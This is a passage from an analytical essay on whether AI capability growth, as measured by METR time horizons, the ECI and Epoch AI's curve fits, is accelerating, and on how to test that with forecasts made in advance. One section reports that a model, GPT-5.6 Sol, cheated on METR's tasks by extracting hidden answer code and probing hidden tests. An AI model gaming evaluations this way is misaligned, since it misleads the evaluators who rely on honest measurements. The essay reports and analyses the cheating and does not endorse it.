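Their mathematical proof supports it less than it might seem to, because the proof concerns a simpler model than the one they fitted. The simpler model multiplies together several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so if three technologies each start with a doubling time of 12 months, together they double the horizon every 4 months. The doubling time rises to 6 months once one technology has flattened and to 12 once two have, and the horizon stops growing after the third flattens. Growth in this model can only slow down, whereas METR's record sped up. The fitted model can match the recent speed-up because its formula includes a "1 +" that the simpler model lacks. A new technology has almost no effect until γ₂ × reasoning is no longer small compared with the 1.

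They also tried this two-part model with other shapes in place of the S-curves:

| Curve | Mean squared error in minutes |
|---|---|
| Two multiplied S-curves | 203.69 |
| Two multiplied splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials) | 511.80 |
| Two multiplied exponentials | 2,874.67 |
| METR's single exponential | 339.93 |
| Single S-curve | 27.37 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that, within their two-part model, S-shaped growth looks more plausible than exponential growth. But they fitted the two-part models to predict success on individual tasks, then graded them by their errors in minutes. On that measure, the model with two exponentials did more than eight times worse than METR's curve. That model becomes a single exponential when the reasoning term shrinks to zero, so it could not have done worse than METR's curve if they had fitted it to minimise errors in minutes. The 2,874.67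 therefore reflects the change of measure at least as much as the shape of the curve.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids the mismatch by fitting and judging every curve on success and failure at METR's tasks. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory, but it applies the theory to individual tasks. Unlike METR's method, it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time, using data from METR's newer suite for models up to GPT-5.2.

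The names of the shapes describe how ability changes over time, with ability measured on a logarithmic scale of human time. The "linear" shape is therefore exponential growth in the horizon itself, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The "quadratic" shape makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially, the "power law" can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and the "saturating" shape is an S-curve in ability.

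The author compared the shapes with a score that estimates how well each predicts results left out of the fit. The four scores were within about 6 points of one another, and the shapes' predicted probabilities matched actual success rates almost equally well. Their forecasts were very different:

| Shape | Horizon of one month: mean date (95% interval) | Horizon of 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
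|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The post uses 125 years because that horizon figures in the AI Futures forecasts of when AI could take over coding. It is 1,500 times as long as a month, so a one-month horizon would have to double about 10.6 times to reach it. At 4.3 months per doubling, that takes a little under four years, consistent with the first row. On the quadratic curve, the same increase takes 25 months.

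Each interval assumes that its shape is the right one, so it leaves out any doubt about the shape. Someone who thought the linear and quadratic shapes equally likely would need a range from 2028 to 2033, and anyone who takes the saturating shape seriously has to add a chance of "never". The author warns that the intervals are too narrow in any case, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

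The author also tried a finite-time singularity, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The Bayesian analysis started with a prior, a range of dates considered plausible before looking at the data, and then updated it. The range barely changed, so the data gave no evidence about when a singularity would happen, or that one was coming. The power law was a little more informative, because its estimated exponent did not support growth slower than exponential. That doesn't rule out the saturating shape, because a power law must bend the same way throughout, while an S-curve in ability can speed up first and flatten later.

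Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more strongly curved shapes looked unlikely to fit the earlier trend. He guessed that the linear shape and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four shapes to the combined data from METR's old and new suites. The differences in score shrank to about 3 points, so it was still unclear which shape fit best, even with seven years of data.

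This result has a weakness, though. With the older models included, the trend has a visible kink at around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the author says a single smooth curve fits poorly. Four curves can score equally well because they all miss the same kink. The obvious rival is two straight lines with different slopes, but the author did not fit this model because each run took so long. The author also prefers to leave out the early models when forecasting. Including and excluding them are both defensible, but the two choices lead to different comparisons. Kwa's point counts against strongly curved shapes only if one process has driven progress since 2019.

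The post also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. For the last AI in the original analysis, apparently Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. The post's statistical model gave two figures, depending on how the horizon is defined. The first definition considers only tasks of average difficulty for their length, and gave about 110 minutes. The second is the length at which the AI solves 80% of all tasks, and gave only 5 minutes, because the hardest tasks pull down the average success rate. Kwa objected that METR's method is closer to the second definition, and the author withdrew the claim that METR uses the first. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had mixed tasks timed on people with tasks whose lengths were only estimated. He recalled hearing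 that, for some tasks with both, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured time. Moving from the first definition to the second delays the forecast of a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the curve, but the choice of shape changes the forecasts more.

### Choosing a shape when the data can't

Since the data hardly favour any of the four shapes, the author of the reanalysis concludes that "your priors rule here". *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes a prior for people who have no theory of what drives AI progress. It is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will, on average, last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of

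t / (T + t)

of changing within the next t years. Counting from 2019, the trend has lasted seven years, so the chance that it changes within two more is 2/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The essay's own rule counts from the last change in the trend, and METR's doubling time appears to have shortened in 2024. Counting from then gives T = 2 and a 50% chance of another change within two years. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of that change, and the last one made the trend steeper.

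## Checking whether a change of speed comes from the measuring instrument

Both the ECI and METR's time horizon have risen faster since 2024 than before. Models may have begun to improve faster, or the same amount of improvement may now raise these two measures more than it used to.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five grew steadily steeper, and ranged from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola.

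Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, used it to predict later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The best curve had the smallest typical error over the following six months. Extra parameters almost always improve a curve's fit to past data, but they improve its forecasts only if they capture a pattern that continues.

| Measure | First forecast used data up to | Verdict |
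|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Sped up |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Sped up |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Sped up |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | Steady |

Across the three measures that sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves also forecast individual measures well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

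Because Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon first, "acceleration" means faster than exponential growth in minutes. This is a stricter test than one in plain minutes. A horizon that goes from 10 to 40 to 160 minutes in yearly steps counts as steady, although the second gain is four times the first, while one that goes from 10 to 40 to 640 minutes counts as accelerating. The other three measures are in index points, so whether they show acceleration depends on the link function.

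The choice of curves slightly favours finding a speed-up. On a rising series, five of the eight curves can only get steeper, and none is an S-curve. Epoch's analysts also knew when reasoning models had come out and how well they had done, and testing on later data doesn't correct for choosing the curves with hindsight. But the straight line was compared with the others on equal terms and did best on WeirdML, so the method doesn't always find a speed-up.

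Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't recently trained models for. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a bend reliably. The post *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into minutes, using human task times estimated by a language model. One curve fits the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026, with a doubling time of roughly five months. This agrees with Epoch's result but isn't independent of it, since both use the same benchmark.

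### How often a steady trend looks like a speed-up

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, for which they knew the true speed of progress. They generated scores for simulated models on simulated benchmarks, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted two joined lines to the best models' estimated capabilities. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

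When capability started growing twice as fast, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. But when capability grew steadily, the method reported a speed-up in 38% of simulations on average, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. Someone who thought a speed-up and steady progress equally likely should therefore be at most 72% confident of a speed-up after a positive result (1 / 1.38), even if the method detected every real speed-up.

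On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. The new slope is 1.95 times the old one, just short of Ho and colleagues' threshold for detecting a speed-up. They recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further study, not to prove them.

The estimated break also comes a little early, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. A jump in capability that September could explain the gap. Two joined lines can't show a jump, so if capability jumped and then grew faster, the fit would place the bend earlier to reach the higher level in time. With these slopes, a jump of 0.14 units, or about five months of progress at the old speed, would move the bend from September to April.

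### Sharper benchmarks as a rival explanation

The essay on the need for an interval scale of capability gives another reason for the bend. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. Adding these benchmarks changes what the index measures. A model that had improved only at mathematics would gain more on an index made up mostly of mathematics, even if its general progress were no faster than before.

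The newer benchmarks also discriminate more sharply between models. According to the essay, those released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. This needn't distort the ECI, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope and adjusts for it. If a model's log-odds of success rise by 3, its capability has risen by 3 units on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but by only 2 units on one with a slope of 1.5. If the fit underestimates the newer slopes, it will overestimate recent gains.

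There is some reason to suspect this, because the fit includes a penalty that pulls the slopes towards zero. In the essay's refit without it, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as steep as the older ones. If 2 is the right ratio and the index uses 1.5, recent progress looks a third too fast compared with earlier progress. Correcting for that would reduce a speed-up of 1.95 times to about 1.5 times. This calculation is rough, since removing the penalty also changes the other estimates and makes them noisier, but it suggests that the penalty accounts for only part of the speed-up.

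Epoch's other measures fit the explanation fairly well. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, and it shows no speed-up. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than those of the later benchmarks, and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. The author acknowledges that he may be seeing what he would like to see. There are only four measures, and two of them are built largely from the same benchmarks, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

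### Where METR's trend bends

The essay makes a similar argument about METR's suite, which joins 66 very short tasks to 162 longer ones. The models' raw scores began to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. A long task is a little like a chain of short ones, so a small improvement in reliability at each step has a larger effect on the whole task. A chain of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and 60% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

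One of METR's checks is evidence against this, at least for recent models. In its March 2026 analysis, which covers models from GPT-4 onwards, METR found that dropping the short tasks changed the time horizons by less than 10%, or about 0.15 doublings. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Epoch's study fitted data from 2023 onwards, so the join between the two sets of tasks can't explain much of the speed-up it found in METR's data.

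The join could still affect comparisons with earlier years. The table below divides METR's record into four stretches. It uses the January 2026 figures for every model except GPT-2, which METR measured only on its older suite.

| Stretch | Horizon | Days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 1,489 | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 426 | 828 days |
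| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 minutes | 287 | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 minutes | 273 | 113 days |

The doubling time of 222 days before GPT-4 depends on the short tasks. During the fast stretch after GPT-4o, the horizon was mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Only the last stretch avoids both problems. Its doubling time of 113 days is good evidence that the horizon grew quickly in 2025, but we would need an equally good figure for the years before to call it a speed-up.

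The lull between GPT-4 and GPT-4o doesn't establish a change of speed, because it rests on two models whose uncertainty ranges overlap (1.6 to 6.9 minutes and 3 to 10 minutes). *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was obviously better than GPT-4, yet METR's ranges for those two models also overlap substantially. If METR's suite missed real progress in 2023 and early 2024, some of the growth it measured later had already happened by then.

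If GPT-4o's true horizon was 10 minutes, the top of its range, the doubling time would be 281 days before GPT-4o and 112 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, which is still a large speed-up. If GPT-4's horizon was also at the bottom of its range, the first doubling time would fall to 161 days. This combination is unlikely, because both models faced much the same tasks, but it shows how much of the 2024 speed-up depends on the estimates for two weak models.

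The capability scores of Ho and colleagues show the same lull. They rise by 0.17 units from GPT-4 to GPT-4o (0.15 a year) and by 0.88 units from GPT-4o to GPT-5 (0.71 a year). So the lull is probably not just an artifact of METR's tasks. Progress may have been slow in 2023, or GPT-4 may have been so good for its date that other models took a year to catch up. If GPT-4 was unusually good, a trend that begins with it will bend upwards even if the long-run speed never changed.

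### A test that could decide

The best way to tell whether models are improving faster or the tests have become more sensitive is to measure all the models on the same tasks. METR's older suite showed a speed-up on a fixed list of tasks, but this doesn't settle the question, because different tasks determine the results for older and newer models. The tasks that show how good GPT-2 was take people a few seconds, and every recent model solves nearly all of them.

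The test therefore needs tasks that both older and newer models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. It should include fields other than mathematics and coding, and all the models should run on the same software. If the best models still improve two to three times as fast after September 2024, new benchmarks can't be the cause. If the speed-up disappears, the rival explanation becomes much more likely. WeirdML is the closest to such a test so far, and its result favours the rival explanation, but it would need several more models from 2023 to provide strong evidence.

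This test gets harder to run every year. When METR moved to its current suite, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old ones.

Simulation would take less work. Ho and colleagues simulated a trend in capability and a trend in the difficulty of benchmarks. Someone could rerun that simulation with capability growing at a steady rate and benchmarks released after 2024 discriminating 1.5 times as sharply, then count how often the method falsely detects a speed-up. If it did so much more often than without the sharper benchmarks, the published speed-up would be weak evidence that capability growth had accelerated.

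### How the doubling time moves with the window

The choice of starting date has a large effect on the estimated speed. METR (2026) published these doubling times, in days, with its *Time Horizon 1.1* suite in January:

| Models released | Older suite, 170 tasks (95% range) | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
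| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The 196.5-day doubling time combines old and new measurements, because METR didn't re-test the models from before 2023. The three windows also overlap, so each row includes all the models in the rows below it. The 130.8-day doubling time, for instance, averages a slower period and a faster one. The 2024 window starts near the end of the lull, which makes its trend as steep as possible.

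Estimates from short windows are also unstable, because a few new models can change them substantially. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on the older suite at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. On those figures, 2024 was only slightly faster than usual and most of the speed-up came in 2025. Five months later, with a few new models included, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days on that suite for the whole period since 2024, shorter than the earlier figure for either year.

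Changing the task suite also changed the measured speed. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also switched to new evaluation software. On the old tasks, this lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, but METR considers the software a minor cause overall.

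The revision had much less effect on the size of the speed-up. It shortened the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 by about a fifth each, so on both suites the trend since 2024 is about 1.5 times as steep as the trend since 2023. The change of suite therefore did not cause the speed-up.

### METR's correction and other choices of analysis

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's fit exaggerated growth. The fit penalised steep success curves, so every model's curve came out slightly too flat. Flattening a curve tilts it around the middle of the data. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, while a weak model's falls to 50% at a shorter one. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

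A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling. Spread over seven doublings, roughly the growth recorded since GPT-4, it lengthens the doubling time by only about 5%, but over a single doubling the increase is almost half. The mistake therefore mattered little for the speed-up of 2024 but was serious for anyone comparing two models released a few months apart.

Other choices matter more for the newest models. In the same analysis, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

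| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Extra successes on short tasks can lower a model's horizon, because failures on those tasks raise it. METR fits a curve on which a strong model hardly ever fails an easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point outwards. The essay attributes this to the suite's very short tasks. However, dropping those tasks changes the horizon by less than 10%, so much of the effect probably comes from longer tasks that still take under 15 minutes.

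The correction for task lengths accounts for measurement error. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks recorded as longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Leaving out the public tasks matters mainly because Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

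Even with the lowest figure in the table, the horizon doubles every 106 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, compared with every 88 days with the published figure. The apparent jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is much less certain. Opus 4.5's corrected horizon is 4 hours 53 minutes, so most of the jump would disappear if Opus 4.6's were 5 hours 20 minutes. A fair comparison would have to adjust both models, though. In its note on the method's limits, METR also warns, crediting Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks could make it misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

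### Release timing and record-setting models

Companies can change the apparent speed of progress by changing how often they release models. Suppose the best model any company could release starts at 0 points and improves by one point a month. In the first year the companies release a model every six months, and in the second year every month. The best available model then averages 3 points in the first year, because it is often months out of date, and 17.5 in the second. Its average rises by 14.5 points, instead of the 12 it would have risen if releases had stayed six months apart, so progress looks about 20% faster.

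To check for this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. One version included only models that beat every earlier model on release, and another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day. The fourth connected record-setting models with straight lines instead of holding the score flat until the next release, which removes the effect in the example. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

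Counting only record-setters also favors models with lucky measurements, and testing more models provides more chances of one. If METR's estimates are usually within a factor of 2, the higher-scoring of two equally good models will on average look about 0.3 doublings too good, and the highest-scoring of ten about 0.8. Going from two to ten models a year would therefore raise the record by about half a doubling, or about two months of progress, even if the models were no better. The real effect is smaller because METR gives all the models much the same tasks, so the errors in its estimates are partly shared. This effect could distort a comparison between two adjacent years but could hardly account for a two- to threefold speed-up.

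### What happens at the top of the suite

METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none that takes more than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

If the success curve has a typical slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 35% of 30-hour tasks, so METR never sees the range in which the model nearly always fails. The problem gets much worse at longer horizons. A model with a 270-hour horizon should complete 90% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 540-hour horizon should complete 95%, so a full doubling of the measured horizon depends on one or two tasks.

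In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three rules. The last column of the table compares each result with the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, released about 20 weeks before METR's report.

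| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% range) | Implied doubling time since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No growth |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 55 days |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | 31 days or less |

Depending on how cheating was scored, progress had either stopped or was almost three times as fast as the trend since 2024. Each scoring rule also has a bias. Counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. If newer models cheat more often, the choice of rule changes the shape of the whole trend.

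METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable when judging the risks of a single model, but a measurement that METR interprets by assuming the trend can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

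### The new suite and a second speed-up

METR released a new task suite in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite adds open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

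The new suite can measure a working week, which the January suite could not, so it removes the January suite's most obvious limit. The doubling time is about 110 days, between METR's earlier figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The increase from 89 days does not show that progress has slowed, because the tasks have changed, and the models and window may have changed too. A proper comparison would use the same models and window on both suites.

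The new suite also helps show how general the 2024 speed-up was. Epoch AI had warned that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models on the result. Models did worse on METR's new tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company, though it does come from real work.

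The same questions have come up about a second speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

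The choice of models also affects the result. Before METR included unreleased models, the estimate was 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone could mean capability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump and a faster pace are hard to tell apart at first. If the old pace was 14 points a year, a single jump of 7 points and a doubling of the pace would both put models 14 points higher after six months. After a year, the gains would be 21 and 28 points, respectively. The unreleased models provide some of those later readings, and thezvi thinks they rule out the single jump.

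Outsiders can't check this by repeating the analysis with a different starting date, a different set of models or an unchanged set of benchmarks because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

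## Testing a trend by forecasts made in advance

A forecaster who publishes a prediction before the data exist can't pick the starting date, models or scale afterwards to get a more convincing curve. Forecasts also partly avoid the problem of having no agreed unit, because some are true or false whatever scale people use to measure capability.

### Predictions that need no unit

The forecast "By the end of 2027, a model will complete at least half of these 20 tasks" can be checked without an agreed unit of capability, because changing the scale doesn't change whether a model has met the threshold. The choice of scale matters only when the forecaster is deciding what to predict.

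Suppose a forecaster thinks that capability follows a curve g over time, and that a model with capability x solves a given task with probability P(x). The forecast for that task at time t is P(g(t)). Now relabel capability with any function f that keeps the order. The curve becomes f(g(t)), and the probability of success at the new label y becomes P(f⁻¹(y)). Together they give

P(f⁻¹(f(g(t)))) = P(g(t))

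which is the original forecast. For example, one forecaster may believe that the time horizon doubles every four months. Another may believe that ability rises by one unit every four months and that each unit doubles the horizon. They will make identical predictions about every task, so no result can favour one over the other. A forecaster who believes that the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every month makes different predictions, and can be proved wrong.

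A successful forecast supports a curve and a scale together as a rule for predicting results, but it doesn't show that capability itself is exponential. The rule is enough for many purposes. For example, a company can use it to estimate when AI will handle week-long tasks without needing a theory of capability.

The threshold still needs careful wording. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, often for poor code quality. Passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers are both thresholds that need no unit of capability, but models may reach them years apart.

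### Fixing the rules before the result

Before making the forecast, the tester should freeze the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the tools, instructions, number of attempts and computing budget used to get a model to do its best), because a change in any of these can look like progress. For instance, GPT-5's horizon rose 55% when METR changed its suite, which equals about three and a half months of progress at the old suite's doubling time. A forecaster who had predicted GPT-5's old result perfectly would have seemed too pessimistic by that amount on the new suite.

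Scoring can matter even more. Depending on how METR treated cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's results could have confirmed almost any forecast.

Each rival curve needs a written prediction, with a range, for a date when the curves differ by more than the measurement error. If two curves predict 20 and 25 hours and the measurement can be wrong by a factor of 2, we will learn almost nothing from the result about which curve is better. When the date arrives, the tester should score every curve by the same rule and publish the failures along with the successes.

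A forecast also needs a rule for missing data. METR warns that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it. A prediction about "the longest horizon METR has published by 31 December" can therefore fail just because METR has not yet measured the best model. It is better to predict the horizon of the best model *released* by that date, whenever METR measures it, and to cancel the test if METR never does.

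A frozen set of tasks becomes too easy as models improve, and developers may train on tasks that become public. The set should therefore stay private and include many tasks that current models can't do. If evaluators still have to replace it, they can run several models on both sets and use the results to convert the old forecasts to the new set.

### From 12 hours to 29 or 96

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in a year and reach 96 hours in February 2027. A linear forecast for the same date is much lower, at about 29 hours. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 214 to 719 minutes in 182 days, and another year at that rate would add 1,013 minutes.

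The next table adds three more rivals. Both S-curves have an early doubling time of four months.

| Rival | Prediction for February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 96 hours |
| S-curve that had reached 5% of its ceiling in February 2026 | 71 hours |
| Doubles every seven months | 39 hours |
| Straight line from GPT-5 | 29 hours |
| S-curve that had reached 50% of its ceiling in February 2026 | 21 hours |

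Suppose the measured horizon is 90 hours and could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way. A true value between 45 and 180 hours would exclude the last three rows but not the S-curve with a distant ceiling. A result of 30 hours would exclude the first two rows but not the other three, one of which is an exponential. So the test could reject the straight line or the four-month doubling time, but it couldn't establish that there is no ceiling or that growth had stopped being exponential.

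February 2027 is slightly too early to distinguish even the straight line from the four-month doubling. If a single measurement can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, it can be compatible with both until their predictions differ by a factor of 4. The predictions differ by a factor of 1.7 after six months, 3.3 after a year, 4 after about thirteen and a half months and 7.3 after 18 months.

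The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. From the two ends of that interval, the four-month doubling predicts between 42 and 528 hours, and the straight line predicts between 9 and 191. The heavy overlap between these ranges understates how well the test can separate the two predictions, because an error in the starting point moves both in the same direction.

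Predicting a multiple of Opus 4.6's horizon avoids much of this problem. The four-month doubling gives a factor of 8 whatever the starting point. The straight line can't give much more than a factor of 3, because it extends for only twice as long after Opus 4.6 as before it. Evaluators could then run Opus 4.6 and the new model on the same tasks and compare the results.

The predictions of 29 and 96 hours both exceed the January suite's 16-hour limit. METR's November suite reportedly measures horizons of about a working week, so it could cover the 29-hour prediction but perhaps not the 96-hour one.

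Horizons this long may also be a poor measure of ability. Cotra, who now works at METR, points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, which is hard to do with a one-hour bug. If AI agents could do the same, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Its horizon could then jump far beyond 96 hours without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead. Anyone who adopts that measure should do so before the forecast is due, because switching afterwards would change the prediction.

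### Scoring the forecasts on tasks

The tester can check the forecasts without estimating a horizon, because METR's success curve converts each prediction in hours into a chance of success on a particular task. With the typical slope of 0.7 used earlier, a model with a 96-hour horizon has a 67% chance of completing a 48-hour task, and a model with a 29-hour horizon has a 37% chance. If the tester uses 20 such tasks, the model would succeed on about 13 under the four-month doubling and on 7 or 8 under the straight line.

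A fair way to score the two rivals is to compare the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. For each task, take the rival's probability of success if the model succeeded, and its probability of failure if the model failed. Multiplying these together for all 20 tasks gives the rival's score, and the ratio of the scores shows how strongly the results favour one over the other:

| Tasks completed out of 20 | Ratio of the scores |
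|---|---|
| 8 | 20 to 1 for the straight line |
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 for the straight line |
| 12 | 6.5 to 1 for the four-month doubling |
| 14 | 74 to 1 for the four-month doubling |

Twenty tasks can be enough to distinguish clearly between the rival forecasts, although a result of 10 or 11 successes would not do so. The calculation treats the tasks as independent, so the ratios should be less extreme if many tasks required the same skill. It also assumes the same success curve for both forecasts, so if both fit the results poorly, the curve could be wrong.

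### Whether a straight past predicts a straight future

Critics of such forecasts say that choosing a scale because past progress forms a straight line on it gives no reason to expect future progress to follow that line. An extreme case is the earlier example that relabels o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by the number of days from o3's release to each model's own.

But that scale has no label for any horizon longer than Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, so we can't use it to predict anything until someone extends it. Opus 4.6 came out 295 days after o3. Its horizon gets the label 632 if we extend the last stretch of the scale in minutes, or 441 if we extend it in doublings, and both are far above the line.

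The logarithm of the horizon is a better candidate, because it gives every task length a number before any model reaches it, so a line on that scale can be used to make predictions that can fail. The line can still mislead, for instance when it passes through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon doubled every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending that rate to Opus 4.5 would have given a horizon of about 640 minutes, twice what METR measured.

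Defenders of straight-line extrapolation point to its record. joelbkr writes that most people distrust such extrapolations at first, then change their minds after seeing the lines predict the future better than their own guesses. That would answer someone who thinks the lines are useless, but people probably remember the lines that stayed straight better than the ones that didn't, and beating someone's guess is easier than beating a rival curve. joelbkr does not present the post as strong direct evidence, and adds that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably tell a break in the trend from noise. Examining particular forecasts, including the failures, would test this defense better.

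### METR's seven-month doubling

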